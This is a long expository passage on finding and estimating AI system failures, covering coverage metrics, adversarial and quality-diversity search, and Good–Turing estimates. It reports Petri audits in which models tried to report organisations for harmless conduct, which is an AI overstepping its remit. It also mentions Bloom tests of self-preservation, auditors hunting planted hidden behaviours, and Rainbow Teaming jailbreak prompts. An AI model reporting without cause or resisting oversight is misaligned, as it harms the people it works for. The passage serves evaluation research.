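Distance-based testing uses only the fact that earlier inputs passed. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses both passes and failures to build a surrogate, a statistical model of the system that takes little compute to run. The surrogate predicts the chance of failure for every possible input and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs give similar results, so its uncertainty is greatest far from the inputs already tested.

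Each round adds three tests and then updates the surrogate:

- The first goes where the surrogate is most uncertain, to look for new failure regions.
- The second goes on a predicted border between passing and failing, to measure how far a region extends.
- The third is a random draw from the predicted failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in use.

In early rounds, the first two tests favour inputs that are common in use. This preference fades, so the search eventually reaches unusual inputs too.

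Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator produced the image for each combination. The network failed 571 of 999 tests, and the failures lay in several separate regions that nobody had specified. The estimated failure rate was 0.58%, so plain sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of tests. The true rate was unknown, so the estimate could not be checked against it.

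They could check the method on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other. They switched off parts of the method and ran each version five times, with 90 tests each time.

| How the method chose tests | Share of tests that failed | Average error in the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Borders only | 41% | 93.7% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 21.7% |
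| Uncertainty and predicted failures | 32% | 10.1% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The version that tested only predicted failures found the most failures, but its estimate was about six times less accurate than the full method's. The version that tested only borders did worst, because without exploration it can stay in one failure region. The version that used only uncertainty was almost as accurate as the full method but found far fewer failures. With only five repetitions, the small difference in accuracy between this last version and the full method may be chance.

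The search varies only angle and distance, so it can't find failures that depend on anything else. If the network failed only at dusk, the search would miss the failure however many tests it ran. Moss and colleagues suggest that future versions could include roll angle, time of day, weather and other runways.

The estimate also depends on the surrogate. For systems that always give the same response to the same input, Moss and colleagues calculate the failure rate from the surrogate's predictions at 250,000 points, without running the real system again. If a small failure region lies among passing tests, the surrogate may predict that it is safe.

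### How a search narrows

Once a search finds one failure, it can usually find more by trying similar inputs. Suppose a system fails on every input in region A (4% of the pool) and region B (1%), and nowhere else. A developer with 200 tests draws inputs at random until one fails, then splits the remaining tests between random draws and variations on known failures. Half of the variations fail, but none reaches the other region.

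| Share of later tests drawn at random | Expected failures found | Chance of finding region B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 20% |
| 10% | 83 | 33% |
| 50% | 50 | 67% |
| All | 10 | 87% |

The search that only varies known failures finds nine times as many failures as random testing, but it misses region B in four runs out of five. Random testing misses it in about one run in eight. A developer who judged these designs by the number of failures they found would choose the one most likely to miss region B.

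In Delecki and colleagues' pendulum simulation, the cross-entropy method narrowed in this way, learning only about falls to one side. In their study of rare-event estimation, Corso and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that a search with a single test distribution underestimated failure rates by 51% on average when the disturbances varied continuously.

With two test distributions, each could focus on one side, and the average estimate was only 4% too low. Four distributions did about as well, so the designer didn't need to know the exact number of failure regions. Adding plain random tests didn't help, possibly because they almost never produced a failure when the true failure rate was about one in 50,000.

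The reward can also narrow a search. A search that rewards near misses between a car and a pedestrian, like those in the survey of safety validation by Corso and colleagues, can find an unexpected way to cause a collision, but that reward would not flag that the same car sometimes stops suddenly on an empty motorway. Even when the reward covers several quantities, those with the largest numerical values can dominate it. The survey's methods all begin with a written safety property, so they find only violations of rules that someone has already stated.

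A faulty grader can misdirect a search. Stanford AIMS Lab warns in its chapter on adversarial testing that some testing methods produce confused answers that graders wrongly flag as harmful. Suppose one input in 1,000 causes a real failure, and ten in 1,000 produce harmless answers that the grader always flags. A random search has a 91% chance of reaching a false alarm before a real failure, and may then spend the rest of its budget on variations of that false alarm. If the grader can't recognise a type of failure, the search gets no reward for finding it and moves on.

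The starting examples matter for the same reason. The Stanford chapter mentions a test set that labeled a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. A search that began with this prompt could produce hundreds of variations and count every helpful answer as a failure.

Human testers face a similar choice between breadth and depth. The Stanford chapter compares 50 people who each spend an hour on many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. Testers given only broad instructions can find unexpected failures, but nobody knows how much of the possible range they have covered. Assigning them categories makes coverage easier to measure but directs their attention to failures that someone has already named.

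### Searches that reward variety

Quality-diversity search is designed to keep one successful find from crowding out the rest. Samvelyan, Raparthy, Lupu and colleagues applied it to language models in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). Their method stores prompts in a grid, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of request along the other. Each cell holds only the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

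In each round, the method picks a prompt from the archive and has a language model rewrite it to fit another cell. It sends the new prompt to the system under test, and a grading model compares the answer with the one from that cell's current prompt. If the new prompt did better, it replaces the old one. Because prompts are compared only within a cell, one very effective prompt can't fill the whole archive.

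If regions A and B in the earlier example were in different cells, the search would keep looking for failures in B however many it found in A. If they were in the same cell, the archive would keep only one of them. The designers also choose the labels on the grid, so although they may not foresee the individual prompts, they have named every kind of harm the search will reward.

Samvelyan and colleagues report that their adversarial prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model they tested. The method kept those prompts because they worked, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The archive of saved prompts is useful as a varied set of problems to fix.

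### Automated auditors

Automated auditors use one language model to investigate another. Anthropic released two of them, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom two months later. Petri is the one that Sheahan and Carroll compared with WildChat. A researcher using Petri writes a short starting instruction for each scenario. An auditing model then plays the user and simulates any tools, adapting the conversation to the tested model's answers. A third model scores the transcript on a list of concerns, such as deception and flattery.

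The pilot used 111 starting instructions on 14 models. In some scenarios, the model under test worked for a fictional organisation and discovered apparent wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the organisation even when its conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The details were surprising, but Anthropic had already described the general behaviour, attempted whistleblowing, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

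Bloom analyses a description of one behaviour, invents scenarios that might provoke that behaviour, runs them and grades the results. Anthropic used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and encouraging a user's delusions. In another test, Bloom had to distinguish ordinary Claude models from versions that Anthropic had deliberately given unusual habits. It succeeded for nine habits out of ten, and a manual check of the tenth found that the ordinary model behaved in much the same way. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour someone has described, but it doesn't show whether Bloom can find a behaviour that nobody described in advance.

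Anthropic tested that ability more directly in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Researchers planted unusual behaviours in models and had automated auditors look for them. One auditor, which held many short conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another had to discover why a model had been behaving badly, and a single investigation found the underlying cause only 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

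These auditors didn't know which behaviour they were looking for, so the results are the clearest evidence here that automated search can find something its operator has not named. However, each model had a planted behaviour to find, and the researchers knew what it was when they judged the reports. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything left to find. The failures it finds are also a biased sample for estimating how many remain.

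### Looking for confident errors

Another approach looks for errors that a system makes with high confidence, often called unknown unknowns. Developers can send uncertain cases to a person for review, but a confident error gives them no reason to check. This approach doesn't require anyone to describe the failing group in advance, but someone must still be able to tell when an answer is wrong.

In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost designed a game that paid online workers to submit web pages they thought a system would misclassify. One task was to detect hate speech. Workers earned more when the system was both wrong and confident. For comparison, the researchers had people check a sample of pages spread evenly over the system's range of scores. The workers' submissions contained a higher proportion of errors, and the errors were more serious. The workers could draw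 on their knowledge of the whole web, so they could find pages that weren't in the developers' pool.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues automated the search in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017). In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it could confidently mistake a white dog for a cat. Their method first divides the classifier's confident predictions into groups with similar features. It then repeatedly chooses a group, has a person label one example from it and records whether the classifier was wrong. Over time, it chooses groups that have produced errors more often, but still tries the others occasionally.

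Across several text and image tasks, the method found more high-confidence errors than the simpler strategies it was compared with. It works best when the errors are concentrated in groups that the available features can separate. For example, if a model misclassified white dogs but the features didn't include colour or anything related to it, the white dogs would be scattered among other groups, and the method would have little to learn from.

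The reward can narrow this kind of search too. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) pointed out that Lakkaraju and colleagues gave each error the same value, regardless of which errors the search had already found. Finding a hundred misclassified white dogs would therefore count for more than finding one misclassified white dog and one misclassified black cat. Bansal and Weld instead rewarded sets of errors that covered more of the inputs the classifier was likely to receive. By that measure, their method did better than the earlier one on four datasets.

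## Does a high coverage score mean that little has been missed?

Not by itself. A coverage score is the share of some list that the tests have touched:

coverage = items touched ÷ items listed.

No failure can lower the coverage score. A listed item counts as touched whether its test passes or fails, and a failure that belongs to no listed item doesn't enter the score.

Suppose a developer lists 20 kinds of risk and tests an assistant once on each, so coverage is 100%. If the assistant fails on 1% of the requests of one kind, it has a 99% chance of passing the single test of that kind. To bring the chance of missing a 1% failure rate below 5% for each kind, the developer would need 299 tests per kind, or 5,980 in total. Coverage would still be 100%, as it was after the first 20 tests, and the tests would still not cover any kind of risk missing from the list.

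Researchers have built such lists from a network's internal units, combinations of input features, clusters of similar inputs and categories of risk.

### Internal units

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number for every input. Ordinary software testers often measure how many lines of code their tests run, but a network runs almost the same lines whatever the input, so the figure tells them little. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. For a set of tests *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*, it is

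(number of neurons *n* with out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one test *x* in *T*) ÷ (number of neurons in *N*),

where out(*n*, *x*) is the neuron's output on input *x*, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

The threshold has a large effect on the score. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage of eight networks before trying to raise it. With the same tests, average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

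Later metrics use longer lists of network states. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes another, which counts pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. A longer list is harder to complete, but nobody knows in advance which states go with failures.

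### Combinations of features

Evaluators can also list features of the inputs, which doesn't require access to the system's internals. For combinations of *k* features,

coverage = combinations of *k* values that appear in at least one test ÷ all possible combinations of *k* values.

Suppose the developer describes each request by ten features, such as its language, its topic and its position in the conversation, and gives each feature four possible values. That makes 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 different inputs. There are 45 ways to choose two of the features and 16 ways to fill in their values, so there are only 720 pairs. Each test contains 45 pairs, and about 30 well-chosen tests can cover all 720, which gives a pair coverage of 100%.

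Now suppose the assistant fails only when a request is in Welsh, concerns a drug dose and comes late in a long conversation. One input in 64 has all three values. If triples occur in the suite as if at random, the chance that 30 tests include this one is

1 − (63/64)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 38%.

A suite with a perfect score would therefore miss the failure about 62% of the time, even though the failure affects 1.6% of possible inputs. Arranging the tests better can't solve this, because each test contains only 120 triples, so 30 tests cover at most 3,600 of the 7,680, or 47%.

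| Features in the combination | Combinations on the list | Chance that 30 random tests include a particular one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 720 | 86% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 38% |
| 4 | 53,760 | 11% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.003% |

Arranging the tests raises the 86% in the second row to 100%, which is useful if most failures depend on one or two features. To catch failures that depend on three, the developer could list all the triples, which would take at least 64 tests to cover. Alternatively, about 190 random tests would have a 95% chance of including the Welsh dosing failure if every combination were equally common, and the developer wouldn't need to list any features. If the failure also depended on whether the patient had kidney disease, and that wasn't one of the ten features, testing all 1,048,576 combinations of those ten could still miss it.

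A computer can learn the features instead. In Input Domain Coverage, a neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the evaluator measures how many combinations of those numbers the tests cover. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that this score correlates strongly with fault detection, which makes it one of the more promising metrics. But the network learns its features from a collection of images, so it may poorly describe kinds of images that are missing from that collection.

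### Clusters and categories

Another way to build the list is to represent each input as a point in a space where similar inputs lie close together, divide the points into clusters, and compute

coverage = clusters that contain at least one test ÷ all clusters.

Kim and colleagues applied this to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The best number of clusters was 40, so 40 images, one from each cluster, scored as high as the full 10,000. They take this to suggest that a small, carefully chosen set can reflect the diversity of a large one. But the other 9,960 images could not raise the score, even though those images would still have been useful for finding failures, since 40 random tests can all pass even when the failure rate is about 7%.

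Categories of risk work in the same way:

coverage = categories with at least one test ÷ all categories.

In AI evaluation, people write the list of categories that coverage is measured against. In *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 283 benchmarks into groups and divided those on risk and reliability into safety, hallucination, robustness and data leaks. They also found that current benchmarks don't evaluate whether a model's process is credible or how it copes with a changing environment. A developer who ran a benchmark from each of the four categories would score 100% for coverage without testing either. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, reserves an area for hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified, but developers can't count those scenarios.

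For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead collected failures before writing the categories. They asked students on a graduate AI course to propose questions that looked easy to people but that leading chatbots got wrong in October 2025. Of about 287 questions, 235 remained after cleaning, and the team then devised 12 narrow categories to fit them. Spatial reasoning was the most common, with 53 occurrences.

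This order lets in failures that nobody had thought to list. But it also guarantees full coverage of the 12 categories, so a full score doesn't show whether anything was missed. The students could submit only mistakes they recognised, and the team removed questions that were too hard for people, so a wrong drug dose that only a pharmacist would notice had little chance of being included.

### Does neuron coverage predict the faults found?

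If neuron coverage were a good guide to the quality of a test suite, suites with higher coverage would find more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on networks that classify images or steer a car. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard attack algorithms, which make small changes to an image until the network's output is wrong. To each algorithm they added a term that favored spreading activity more evenly over the neurons, which raises coverage. They varied the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites containing more than 200,000 images.

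They then calculated how coverage correlated with three desirable properties. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 results for each property.

| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
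| How evenly the network's answers spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations with faults came from the same network under the same attack. Under the other attack, that network's correlations at the same two thresholds were weak and negative. As the reward for coverage rose from zero to its highest setting, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%.

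These results are a good reason not to generate tests by maximising neuron coverage, but they are weaker evidence about suites whose coverage is high for some other reason. The algorithm's reward for coverage competes with the attack, so a stronger reward would probably make fewer attacks succeed even if coverage were a useful sign elsewhere. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe a lack of correlation but do not call the metric useless, and they warn mainly against using it as the objective.

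Earlier work had raised similar doubts. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding in its title. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the successes that other researchers had reported. Inputs designed to fool a network are found throughout the finely divided space that these metrics define, whereas natural inputs are very sparse there. A search for inputs that fool the network will therefore find faults and raise coverage at the same time, so the search, rather than the increase in coverage, probably explains the reported successes.

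*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) examined whether high coverage goes with a better network. It also compared retraining based on coverage with existing adversarial training, which uses images designed to fool the network. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) re-examined the link between coverage and quality. In a review of recent studies, Kim and colleagues report that higher coverage does not always go with a better model.

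### Attempts to repair the metric

One response was that neuron coverage counts the wrong neurons. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) measures coverage of only the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, and reports that the resulting score is useful on several datasets and against several attacks.

Yuan and colleagues made a different case in 2023. A threshold, they argued, throws away most of what a neuron's output reveals, and counting neurons one at a time ignores how they vary together. Their replacement, Neural Coverage, has no threshold and no list. For a layer of *m* neurons it is

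(1/*m*²) × Σ |cov(*i*, *j*)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neurons and cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of their outputs over the tests. The total score adds up the layers. The more widely the outputs vary, the higher the score.

In their critical review of this metric, Kim and colleagues show that, without a list, running more tests can lower the coverage. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a single neuron, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that would reduce the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the score is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images of ImageNet, a large collection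 of photographs, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest for the same images.

They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case they tried. Neural Coverage has no maximum either, so a developer can use it to compare two test suites but not to decide when to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues also object more broadly to how researchers judge these metrics. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a suite of adversarial images (images altered to fool the network) should have higher coverage than an ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A few extreme inputs can expose many faults while covering very little, and a broad set of ordinary inputs can cover a lot without exposing any.

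They tested a related assumption with 101 copies of a network, each containing a deliberate fault. The ordinary test images detected 44 of the faults. A slightly altered version of the images detected 46, although Yuan and colleagues' ranking placed it lower because the alterations did not change the network's answers. A difference of two faults doesn't show that the altered images are better, but it makes ranking them as clearly worse hard to justify.

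Most studies of neuron coverage have used adversarial images as their only faults, so they provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes on unaltered inputs, which are what most users encounter. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing metrics on many kinds of real or planted faults, and note that no comprehensive collection of real faults exists.

### Coverage in language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image networks. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes neuron coverage for language models as largely unexplored, and sets out to evaluate whether coverage reveals errors, reflects the diversity of a test suite and helps generate new tests.

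There are reasons to expect it to work less well. *RACC* (2026) argues that harmful answers depend on the meaning and context of a request, and that counting every neuron equally hides the relevant signals in noise. It proposes measuring coverage only on the internal representations most closely related to safety. This should make the score easier to interpret, but it also limits the score to representations that researchers already connect with safety. A harmful behaviour that involves other parts of the model would not affect the score.

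### Using a model's concepts to find gaps in benchmarks

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to find out what benchmarks leave out. Its list of concepts comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable concept, and another language model writes a label for it. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, contains about 65,000 concepts.

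The method has three steps:

1. Run each benchmark question through the model and record how active each concept is, averaged over the words and word fragments in the question. Call this *s*<sub>*c*,*i*</sub> for concept *c* and question *i*.
2. Add up each concept's activity over the benchmark and divide by the average total for all concepts. A result of 1 means average coverage, and a result near 0 means that the benchmark lacks the concept.
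3. Grade the model's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, written *m*<sub>*i*</sub>, and calculate its performance on each concept as Σ *m*<sub>*i*</sub> *s*<sub>*c*,*i*</sub> ÷ Σ *s*<sub>*c*,*i*</sub>.

For example, suppose a concept about time has an activity of 0.8 in one question and 0.2 in another, and the model gets only the second right. The model's performance on that concept is 0.2 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 20%, although it answered half the questions correctly.

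Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five open models with two to eight billion parameters: Llama, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The ten benchmarks in the main suite covered factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. They also looked at several other benchmarks, including SWE-Bench for coding and MMLU for general knowledge.

For Llama, the ten benchmarks together lacked only 314 concepts, so they covered about 99% of the list if any appearance counts as coverage. The missing concepts included explaining why the assistant needs more information, explaining its own limitations, and regulatory compliance. Coverage of the rest was very uneven. Discussion of English Premier League football was among the ten best-covered concepts, while maintaining professional boundaries in role-play was among the ten worst. The 99% figure doesn't show this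 unevenness, because a concept that barely appears counts the same as one that appears everywhere.

Individual benchmarks left out much more, with all but one lacking at least 30% of the concepts. This is often reasonable, since a mathematics test doesn't need to cover football. To find the omissions that matter, Bohacek and colleagues had another language model pick out missing concepts that fit each benchmark's purpose. AGI Eval, which draws on human exams, lacked a concept for assessing evidence thoroughly and objectively. SWE-Bench had very little on compilers or computer security, and none of the 12 software projects behind it is a compiler or a security tool.

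The method also looks for concepts on which a model does badly. Llama did best on concepts related to programming and to expressing a commitment to help. It did worst on politely refusing inappropriate requests and keeping professional boundaries, and had trouble with time and palindromes. Some of these results may reflect harder questions instead of a specific weakness, because the method does not adjust for the difficulty of the questions in which a concept appears.

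### How well do the gaps hold up?

The most convincing check uses evidence from outside the method. Based on the concept scores, MMLU appeared to have no questions about the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis. Bohacek and colleagues searched the benchmark for keywords and read through it, and found no questions on either topic.

Other checks mainly show that the scores are stable. In 100 repetitions, each with a random fifth of the questions removed, the standard deviation was 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. Removing the questions most closely linked to the best concepts lowered median performance by 0.6%, and removing those most closely linked to the worst raised it by 1.3%. The formula would produce roughly the same changes for any group of questions that the model answers well or badly, so this result doesn't show that the labels are right. Analysing Llama with Gemma's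 dictionary gave similar themes but not the same individual concepts.

Qwen3-4B had scored poorly on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names", so Bohacek and colleagues tested this suspected weakness directly. They gave the model a logic problem about two unnamed people ten times, and it was right eight times. When they named the people Omar and Mahmoud, it was right three times out of ten. They regard this as direct evidence of a bias, but they used only one problem and 20 answers, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the names made no difference. They also didn't test a version with English names, so adding any names could have had the same effect.

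### What the list of concepts may omit

The list can contain only concepts that the model represents and the autoencoder has captured. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect anything absent from the model. If regulators approve a drug after a model's training ends, the model may have no concept for it and the benchmark may have no questions about it. The coverage score would then be the same as if the drug did not exist. The model is also likely to give bad advice in such cases.

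A benchmark can also cover individual concepts but miss combinations of them. The two gaps in MMLU appeared only when Bohacek and colleagues looked at pairs of concepts, such as "Cuba" together with "invasions or military conflict". A dictionary of 65,000 concepts has about 2.1 billion pairs. No benchmark could cover them all, and most make no sense, so someone still has to decide which are worth checking.

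The labels also limit what a person can find. For Mistral, they were mostly short fragments, and few made sense, so an evaluator could see that a benchmark lacked a feature without knowing what the feature meant. Because there were tens of thousands of concepts, the team relied on another language model to choose the important ones, and a gap in any concept the model didn't choose would be easy to overlook.

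One remedy is to add a list that doesn't come from the model. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testing gives more assurance when evaluators combine measures that depend on a network's structure with measures that don't. Bohacek and colleagues considered using a separate text-analysis model to describe the questions, but decided against it because the gaps would no longer reflect what the tested model represents. That independence is useful for finding concepts the tested model lacks. An evaluator could use a separate model to compare benchmark questions with real requests, and might then notice that users often ask about the new drug but no benchmark question covers it. The comparison would work only for topics that users have already raised.

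## Can the failures not yet seen be estimated?

A coverage score is measured against a list, so it can't account for failures that nobody listed. The Good–Turing estimate works without one, using the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once in testing to estimate how likely the next test is to show a new kind. It doesn't reveal what the unseen failures are, how many kinds remain or how much harm they would do.

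*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) traces the method to Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma codes during the Second World War. I. J. Good published it in 1953. Biologists had a similar problem when they had caught some of the species in a forest and wanted to know how many others lived there. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's writings as the forest and words as species. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in his known works.

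### Counting the kinds seen once

Suppose a developer runs 5,000 tests and finds 12 kinds of failure. Seven kinds appeared once, two appeared twice and three appeared more often. The estimate is

kinds seen once ÷ number of tests = 7/5,000 = 0.14%.

About one further test in 700 should therefore show a kind of failure that the first 5,000 did not.

To see why this works, let *q<sub>k</sub>* be the chance that a single test shows failure kind *k*. After *n* tests, that kind is still missing with probability (1 − *q<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the expected chance that the next test shows a missing kind is

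Σ *q<sub>k</sub>* (1 − *q<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. The same kind appears exactly once with probability *n* *q<sub>k</sub>* (1 − *q<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives

Σ *q<sub>k</sub>* (1 − *q<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>,

which is almost the same sum, because 1 − *q<sub>k</sub>* is close to 1 for a rare failure. The argument assumes nothing about the number of kinds or how common each one is. It does assume that the tests are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same throughout.

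The estimate is rough because only seven kinds of failure were seen once. A standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of √(7 + 2 × 2)/5,000, or 0.07%, and a 95% interval of about 0.01% to 0.27%. If the developer finds no failures, the estimate is zero, and the 3/*n* limit of 0.06% is the safer figure to report.

A missing mass of 0.14% could consist of 14 kinds that each occur in one test in 10,000, or 1,400 kinds that each occur in one in a million. They could all be formatting errors, or one could be a fatal dose. A related formula, Chao1, gives a lower bound on the total number of kinds from the numbers seen once (*f*<sub>1</sub>) and twice (*f*<sub>2</sub>):

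kinds found + *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>) = 12 + 49/4 ≈ 24.

If one of the seven had appeared twice, the result would be 18 instead of 24. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) calls such estimates fragile because small changes in a few rare counts can alter them substantially.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. Suppose the 12 kinds account for 40 failures. The estimate would be 40/5,000, or 0.8%, if the developer treated every failure as a separate kind, and zero if the developer treated them all as one kind. The developer therefore has to choose the rule for sorting failures before seeing the results.

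### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to the software under test. Crashes are usually too rare to count by kind, so he counted paths, the different routes an input can take through the code. He ran a widely used fuzzer, AFL, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images.

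| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

These figures would help an engineer decide when to stop. The expected wait for a new path was about a minute and a half after 12 hours and about 15 minutes after 24 hours. The estimate of the total number of paths was less reliable. The figures at 12 hours imply about 6,370 paths, but by the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

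No input crashed the program all week. Böhme argues that the estimated chance of new behaviour still gives an upper limit on the chance of a crash, which he calls the residual risk. If nothing has crashed so far, any crash would be a new kind of behaviour, so a crash can't be more likely than new behaviour in general.

That is true of the actual probabilities, but the estimate can fall below both of them. Suppose a developer sorts an assistant's answers by topic, and after 5,000 tests every topic has come up many times. No topic has appeared only once, so the estimate is zero. Yet if the assistant recommends a dangerous dose in one answer in 5,000, the tests had a 37% chance of missing it. Counting topics does little to reveal a rare failure within a common topic.

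Böhme also ran AFL on six open-source programs, ten times each, for 100 hours a run. Nobody knows the true total number of paths in these programs, so Böhme used each run's own figure at 100 hours as the reference. For four programs, the average estimate of the total came within 10% of the reference in the first 12 hours, and the other two took 48 hours. The measured error had to shrink as the runs approached 100 hours, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

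The results for one program, libxml2, are a better check on the estimate because Böhme continued testing it for 800 hours. The average number of paths found rose from 7,656 at 100 hours to 10,846 at 800 hours. A large increase was to be expected, since the estimate at 100 hours was that only 66% of paths had been found.

### When the search learns from its results

AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and generates variations on them, so its chance of finding each path changes during the run. This breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution. After ten minutes on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling. A single lucky input can let AFL reach a large part of a program, and this can't be predicted from the earlier counts.

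The error can be worse in an AI evaluation. In the earlier example of two failure regions, A and B, a search that only varied known failures usually missed region B. Such a run typically finds failures in region A about a hundred times and finds no kind of failure exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore zero, even though the next random input has a 1% chance of falling in region B.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for non-adaptive testing substantially understate the risk under adaptive search. The chance of finding a given error rises as the search adapts, but the counts behind the estimates include earlier tests from when that chance was lower. An engineer who relied on these estimates could stop testing far too early. Böhme and his co-authors developed new estimators that account for the rising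 chance of finding an error.

The estimate can also be too high. One run of a program passes through many blocks of code, and the usual method counts every block seen once as a separate discovery. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which 99 runs leave four blocks seen once, for an estimate of 0.04. The hundredth run enters a long, unexplored branch, which raises the number of blocks seen once to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

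Their solution, adapted from a method by Ma and Chao, counts the runs that contain at least one such block. There are three, so the estimate is 3/100, or 0.03. On eight programs, the median error was a fifth of the usual method's. A tester who waited for the estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would waste about a seventh as much time. The new method also assumes a fixed distribution, but it still reduced the error by up to a factor of ten under adaptive search.

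The same correction would also work for long conversations with an assistant, because one conversation can contain several failures. If the seven kinds of failure seen once in the first example came from four conversations, the estimate would be 4/5,000, or 0.08%, instead of 0.14%.

### What weighted tests change

The Good–Turing estimate describes the test distribution. If a developer draws half the tests from risky requests, 0.14% is the estimated chance that another test drawn the same way will show a new kind of failure. The chance that the next real request will show one may be very different.

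Importance weights can convert one into the other. For each kind seen once, the developer takes the input *x* that produced it and adds its importance weight instead of adding 1:

(1/*n*) × Σ *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), summed over the kinds seen once.

If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the chance that a real request leads to failure kind *k*, the expected value of this sum is

Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* (1 − *q<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

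This is very nearly the expected chance that a real request leads to a kind of failure missing from the tests.

Take the earlier assistant whose filter flags 1% of requests, with half of the 5,000 tests drawn from flagged requests, so that flagged results have a weight of 0.02 and routine ones 1.98. The unweighted estimate is 0.14% wherever the seven kinds appeared, but the weighted one varies a hundredfold:

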